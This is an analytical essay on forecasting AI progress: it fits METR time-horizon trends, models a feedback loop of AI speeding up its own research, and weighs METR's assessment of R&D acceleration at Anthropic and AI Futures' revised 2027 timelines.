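After GPT-5's release in August 2025, a forum user used a chart of AI 2027's superexponential curve to read off a forecast for the end of that year, an 80% horizon of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and the record was 32 minutes. Some of METR's alternative success curves would double these measurements, but the forecast would still be several times too high.

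Lifland confirmed, when titotal asked, that the model had not generated the chart. Its caption gave a shrinkage of 15% instead of 10%, and the version on the AI 2027 website showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Starting from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve with 10% shrinkage reaches 65 minutes by December 2025, before any speed-up from AI research. With 15% shrinkage it reaches 69 minutes, and an exponential reaches 60.

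All three are still about twice the measured record. The 80% horizon had been doubling about every eight months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the assumed starting pace was too fast. This is evidence against the forecast but not specifically against shrinking doubling times, because nine months was too short to distinguish the curves. AI Futures attributed 0.6 years of its December delay to the slow growth of 80% horizons, and noted that this ignored Opus 4.5's better result on the 50% horizon.

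The same assumptions fit 50% horizons better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the curve with 10% shrinkage gives 6.7 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12 hours, and 30 hours at the release of GPT-6 Astra, compared with the working week reported in the press. An exponential that keeps doubling every 4.5 months gives only 16 hours for Astra. One that doubles every 3.4 months gives 40, so a faster constant pace fits as well as shrinking doubling times. By the end of 2027, however, the shrinking curve reaches about five working years and the faster exponential about half a working year.

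The result also depends on when doubling times are assumed to have started shrinking. David Rein told AXRP that the first version of METR's chart, made in December 2024 from that year's models alone, already showed a doubling time of four months. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last, starting from that pace in mid-2024, doublings would have averaged about two and a half months between then and November 2026, and the latest would have taken just over one month. Press reports of METR's update give 3.6 months, which is hard to reconcile with 10% shrinkage. Shrinkage of 5% would have given an average of 3.3 months, close enough to the reported figure that it cannot be ruled out.

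Rein said in September 2025 that METR did not know whether growth was superexponential. With very low confidence, he guessed that it was a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time. Even Kokotajlo leaned against treating the recent speed-up as the start of growth toward infinite time horizons, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks where he had no reason to think growth was superexponential. He thought it more likely that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning at a rate they could not sustain.

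### A horizon measured against people

Kokotajlo's definition is close to the human-relative horizon, the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates it from the success curves that METR fits to models and people:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log2 t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in minutes. The constant a describes reliability on one-minute tasks, and b describes how fast reliability falls as tasks get longer. For METR's human baseline, b is 0.38, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, b is 0.58, so each doubling cuts them by 44%.

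The curves for a model m and the human baseline h cross where their chances of success are equal, at

t = 2^((a_m − a_h)/(b_m − b_h))

This crossing point is the human-relative horizon. GPT-5's is about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon, because it still outperformed the human baseline on tasks where both usually failed. If a model is more reliable than people on short tasks and its reliability falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, the curves never cross on longer tasks. When the two values of b are equal, the denominator is zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

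The horizon rises very steeply near that point. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 440 minutes, with a gap of 0.20 between its b and the human one. Halving the gap while keeping a the same would double the exponent in the formula and so square the number of minutes, to about 194,000. If the gap closes at a steady rate, the logarithm of the horizon follows a hyperbola with q = 1, as a commenter on the post noticed. This makes the horizon's curve much more extreme than AI 2027's.

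The estimate of 444 billion minutes is so large because Claude Opus 4.5's b was 0.40, only 0.02 above the human value. With a b of 0.42 and the same 50% horizon, the estimate would have been about 8 million minutes. METR cannot measure b that precisely. Its March 2026 correction to the success curves could also have moved Opus 4.5's b away from the human value, although the human curve might have changed as well.

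### The statistical case for a hyperbola

The post compared an exponential and a hyperbola using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. The hyperbola had three constants and the exponential two. Akaike weights turn the scores into shares of support that add up to 1.

| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
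| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two curves are thus practically tied on METR's measure. The 0.99 is less decisive than it looks because it comes from few models and does not include Opus 4.5. The post left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because METR had tested them in unusual ways, and such choices strongly affect the weights. It also compared only two curves, so the result doesn't rule out a double exponential or a trend with a break.

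The theoretical case depends on b falling steadily towards the human value, but the evidence for this is weak. One commenter looked at the ratio between each model's 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on b and rises as b falls. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4, 5.2 for GPT-5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then 10.6 for Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that a regression on OpenAI's models alone showed a statistically significant fall in b. Across all companies, the trend became significant only with Opus 4.5.

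Extrapolating b instead of the horizon moved the predicted pole from 2026 or 2027 to about 2029, with wide error bars. The version of METR's analysis that predicted best gave every model the same b. If models did share one b, and it was above the human value, the denominator would not shrink, and steady gains in a would make the human-relative horizon grow exponentially, with no pole.

### Overtaking a baseline

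The assumed human success rate has some effect on the predicted date and a far larger one on the current horizon. With METR's actual baseline, in which people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks, the hyperbola put the pole at 2 September 2026. Assuming a 50% success rate on those tasks moved the pole to 28 December 2026, and assuming 80% moved it to 16 April 2027. The 50% assumption also cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

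In calendar time, 444 billion minutes is about 840,000 years. No one has tested a model or a person on a task anywhere near that long. That figure is the task length at which the fitted curves for Opus 4.5 and the human baseline would meet, where the success rate on both curves is roughly 1 in 200,000.

A pole in this measure means that the model has overtaken the human baseline at every task length. According to the post, an infinite value is therefore not a problem here, though it would be for a physical quantity. It doesn't require unlimited ability or infinitely fast progress, because a and b can change smoothly while the crossing point goes to infinity. For example, a model with the human b of 0.38 and a 50% horizon of two hours would beat METR's baseline on tasks of every length, but it would still fail 76% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 78% for the people in the baseline.

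Opus 4.5's flat success curve made its human-relative horizon very long but kept its 80% horizon down to 27 minutes. If its b had fallen another 0.02, to the human value, and its 50% horizon had stayed the same, its human-relative horizon would have become infinite, while its 80% horizon would have fallen to 23 minutes.

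## Whether AI research by AI bends the curve upward

If a model overtakes METR's human baseline, the human-relative horizon goes to infinity, even if the pace of AI research hasn't changed. A stronger claim is that the research itself will keep speeding up because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. This is the feedback loop from Kremer's population model, with AI systems in place of people. Lifland and Jurkovic added such a speed-up to AI 2027's shrinking doubling times, but in 2025 they had to guess its size. In November 2026, METR published an estimate from inside Anthropic.

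### The feedback equation

The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = gA^p

where A is the capability of the best AI, set to 1 today, g is today's growth rate, and p is the strength of the feedback. For p = 1 the percentage growth rate stays constant and A = e^(gt). For any other p the solution is

A = (1 + (1 − p)gt)^(1/(1 − p))

If p is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero when gt = 1/(p − 1). A has a pole at that time, and its curve is a hyperbola with q = 1/(p − 1). If p is below 1, A still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

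| gt | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

If capability initially doubles every four months, gt reaches 0.5 after just under three months. At that point the three curves are within 5% of one another, even though the curve with p = 1.2 becomes infinite 26 months later. That curve takes more than a year to reach twice the value of the exponential.

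The value of p depends on the scale used to measure capability. Using the square root of A instead of A would double p − 1, so p would stay on the same side of 1. On a logarithmic index such as the ECI, p = 1 means a constant number of points per year, and p above 1 means the yearly gain grows as the index rises.

### What sets p

The growth of A depends on how much effort goes into research and on how hard the remaining problems are. A common way to write this is

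(1/A)·dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace.

The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. With β = 0.3 and constant effort, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 19%. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that AI companies already need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace.

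If AI does the research, effort rises with capability. Suppose that R is proportional to A^s. Then

p = 1 + λs − β

and there is a pole if λs is greater than β. Limits on computing power and experiments enter through s. A better model can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run still occupies the same chips for the same number of days. If coding made up a third of the time a project takes, then even instant coding would make research only 1.5 times as fast.

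With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, p is 1.2 if s is 1, 1 if s is 0.6, and 0.8 if s is 0.2. Nobody knows these constants well enough to tell the three cases apart. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in METR's *Notes* a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

Feedback can speed up progress a good deal without reaching that threshold. Companies also add staff and chips from outside the loop. If this outside effort grows at a steady rate n, so that R is the outside effort multiplied by A^s, A eventually settles at the growth rate

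r = λn/(β − λs)

at which the extra effort just makes up for the harder problems. Without any feedback the rate would be λn/β. The loop therefore multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − x), where x = λs/β is its strength as a fraction of what a pole requires. A loop at half that strength doubles the pace for good and never produces a pole.

The change to the new pace is also slow. Suppose β is 0.3 and capability is doubling every four months when a half-strength loop switches on. The growth rate then takes nearly two years to get halfway to its new level. Throughout that time the curve bends upward on a logarithmic chart, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for the start of a hyperbola.

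### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

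According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this index after October 2025 as before. Taking the other evidence into account, most of the METR staff involved thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this judgement to well-specified tasks and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

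| Estimate of the speed-up | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | thezvi |
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | thezvi |
| AECI, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 | thezvi |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 (September) | at least 1.5 | thezvi |

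The 1.9 figure compares one average rate with another, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. It also depends on where the break between the two periods falls. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it calculated a speed-up of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, which was released about ten weeks later. The second figure is based on a much shorter stretch of data, so a single strong model has a large effect on the slope.

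METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related worry that the pace from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling comes from comparing against a slow period.

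The restriction to well-specified tasks matters too, because the index mostly contains tasks that are easy to check. Earlier in 2026, METR's researchers reviewed AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. According to METR's summary, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. So even if a benchmark index grows twice as fast, useful research may not.

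METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal. It also acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret it.

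Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the details commercially sensitive and thought publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He shared many of METR's conclusions, although he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

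For outsiders, the case therefore rests largely on METR's judgement and on an index whose newest scores come from models they cannot test. This evidence is better than a company's word alone, since METR had no reason to favour a high figure and its staff had not expected one, but it isn't enough to estimate p.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's share growing later. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own.

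If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.7. The same adjustment changes METR's plausible range from 1.3–3 to about 1.2–2.6. METR's central figures therefore imply that AI has caused less than a doubling, and they fit Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5 quite well.

Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group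 says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had probably crossed that threshold.

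Staff surveys gave much higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, citing the small sample, how the company framed the questions, and earlier research on how badly people judge such gains.

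The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, if code quality had not changed, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

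How much extra code raises research output depends heavily on the share of research that is coding. In one textbook formula, output is (code)^w × (other work)^(1 − w), where w is that share. Eight times as much code doubles output if w is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 if w is one half. The gain is smaller if AI-written code is longer or worse than what people wrote before.

Progress also speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does. With λ = 0.5, doubling every researcher's output makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and making it 1.7 times as fast takes nearly three times the effective effort. So a twofold gain per researcher would be too small to explain METR's central estimate, while a twelvefold gain would make progress 3.5 times as fast, which is above METR's whole range.

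Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Their finding does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth of one input, training compute, at one company.

How a company divides its computing power can matter as much as the total. If *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* was right that the boost from scaling up reinforcement learning would fade in 2026 or 2027, a temporary source of growth was running out just as AI's contribution was increasing. Overall growth could then have stayed steady, as it roughly did in Epoch's index, even with strong feedback.

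### Unreleased models and the public record

The public scores do not show the doubling that METR found. As thezvi concedes, someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. The later points on Anthropic's curve come from unreleased systems, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. These points raised the estimate from roughly 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9.

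Delaying model releases can hide an acceleration from the public only temporarily. If a company always released its models six months after finishing them, public scores would follow the same curve as internal ones, six months late. A doubled slope in the scores of Anthropic's internal models should therefore appear in its public models during 2027, unless the delay keeps growing or Anthropic never releases its best systems.

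Released models are usually dated by their release, which can be months after training ends. If internal models were dated by the end of training, the newest points would be too far left on the chart, and that alone would bend the curve upward. Using the same dating rule for all models removes the problem.

The index may also fail to measure the progress that matters most for feedback. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic specialised the model for internal work. A model specialised in this way could strengthen the feedback loop without raising the index much.

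Epoch's results since September are too few to settle the question. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic's best public score rose at 6.5 points a year, or 15 using the higher score Fable 5.1 had by late October. The second rate is doubtful because Epoch may have raised Fable 5's score too. Neither rate is evidence that Anthropic's public models had been gaining nearly 30 points a year.

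Epoch's straight line would put the frontier at about 168 by late November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index. If the slope had nearly doubled when Astra came out, the frontier would be at about 172. The forecasts differ by only four points, and the 90% interval for a single new record is about nine points wide, so it will take a few more releases to tell which is closer.

### AI Futures moves its forecast to 2027

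AI Futures changed its forecast sharply five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, and they place this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of that size by November.

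The group now focuses on what it calls a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, previously gave this an even chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now consider it likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

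They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste (judgement about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
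| AI Futures' own model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

Three of these methods extend a trend in AI's abilities or use without modeling any further acceleration from automation, and they still forecast a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts therefore don't require hyperbolic growth, but they assume that a linear trend in research taste, or in the share of tasks that AI handles, continues until full automation. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, as they often are when a trend in percentages approaches 100%.

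Feedback has a larger role in the last row. The group ran its existing model many times with different constants and kept only the runs that agreed with METR's estimate. Such runs were rare, so they combined unusual values, including a higher starting level of research taste. This filtering works well when the model's structure is right and only its constants are uncertain. But the model had just been badly wrong about the pace of progress, so its structure may be wrong too. The group tried to work out why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

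Requiring the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the predicted progress slower, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 within six months sounds like rapid acceleration. Lifland and colleagues explain that most runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November had been growing even faster. So the forecast depends on how AI's contribution has changed over time, which the public part of METR's report hardly shows.

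METR's lower plausible figure would be much less surprising. A total speed-up of 1.3, with 80% credited to AI, leaves about 1.24 from AI, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected for 2026, according to thezvi. In February, Thomas Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures model, with eight constants, had projected 99% automation of AI research around 2032. AI Futures published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none large enough to undermine the main conclusions.

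### Minutes at OpenAI and Google

Naam looked for feedback in records of what AI does inside the companies. In September OpenAI published its systems' monthly success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths from January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

Naam calculates that the systems handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons give about six hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

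Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the time generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Real assignments are also messier than METR's tasks.

A constant gap would not change the growth rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at four months each delays any given horizon by 20 months. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap widened between June and October, because task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. But researchers give harder assignments to better models, so the success rate at a given length can stagnate while the models improve. The benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks are fixed, but they are not tasks that anyone needs done.

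This evidence strongly suggests that AI was not yet running long research projects on its own in the autumn of 2026. It counts less against METR's estimate, because Anthropic's staff said most of the help came from assisting human researchers. Researchers can save a lot of time by handing over many 15-minute jobs and checking the results. But the need for frequent checks keeps s low, since human attention limits how much research the AI can do. s would not rise much until AI was capable enough for researchers to skip most of the checks.

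In September, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If that means that x, the loop's strength relative to the threshold for sustaining itself, is between 0.1 and 0.2, the formula above gives a long-run pace 1.11 to 1.25 times what it would be without feedback. A lasting pace of 1.7 times requires x of about 0.41. This comparison is rough because Naam may have defined strength differently, but it suggests that the two sides are closer than their headlines imply. METR's low figure, which attributes a factor of 1.24 to AI, is almost at the top of Naam's range, and METR's central figure is still well below the threshold if the present pace would last.

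A sudden rise in research effort can push the pace above its long-run level until harder problems bring it back down. The rise can also be an early stage of feedback that strengthens as AI takes over more of the work. In that case, λ, β and s would not be constant, and p could pass 1 later even if it is below 1 today. A single measurement of the pace is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### A step, a new slope or a continuing bend

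The speed-up would be a single step if Mythos and its successors brought a one-off gain. For example, a much larger model or a new training method can raise scores quickly for some months before progress returns to the old rate. Anthropic catching up with its competitors would have a similar effect, and Naam thinks this accounts for a large part of the acceleration in the company's public record. But Fable 5 took the top score on Epoch's index in June, so catching up can explain Anthropic's gains before then better than any since.

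A new steady slope would repeat the pattern Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived: a jump, then faster growth at a fairly constant rate. Feedback below the threshold also leads to a steady slope eventually, and a change in who leads can produce one too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share increased. If Anthropic kept up that rate, the total would settle at tenfold annual growth.

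The third possibility is a bend that continues because p is above 1. Suppose the growth rate rose smoothly to twice its old level while the time horizon doubled five times, a 32-fold increase. The growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1), and 32^(p − 1) equals 2 if p is 1.2. A hyperbola with q = 5 would therefore have produced about this doubling of the growth rate, but so would a single break.

In April, Anthropic estimated its earlier rate of progress at about 15.5 AECI points a year. The next table shows how many points its best internal model would gain after October 2026 under each of the three assumptions. The hyperbola starts at 1.9 times that earlier rate, with q = 5 for the time horizon and five AECI points per doubling of the horizon. It reaches its pole a little under 15 months after October 2026, around the end of 2027.

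| Months after October 2026 | Step: back to the old rate | New slope: 1.9 times the old rate | Hyperbola with p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 12 | 16 | 29 | 61 |

By the spring of 2027, a return to the old rate should be easy to recognise if Anthropic publishes scores for its internal models or lets METR see them again. The new slope and the hyperbola would be harder to tell apart, because they would differ by only about four points, slightly more than past revisions to Epoch's index. After a full year, they would differ by more than 30 points.

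An upward bend over the next six months would still fit feedback with p below 1, because the move to a higher steady pace can take several years. In that case the growth rate eventually levels off, whereas in a hyperbola it keeps rising. Data on the inputs would also help. If the pace keeps rising while spending, staff and computing power grow no faster than before, AI's own contribution must be increasing, but if it rises only when spending does, the feedback is weaker than it looks.

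Anthropic could settle part of this soon. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's analysis of how fast its models are improving. With consistently dated AECI scores for both released and unreleased models, outsiders could fit all three curves. If they also knew how much effort went into each model, they could begin to estimate λ and β.
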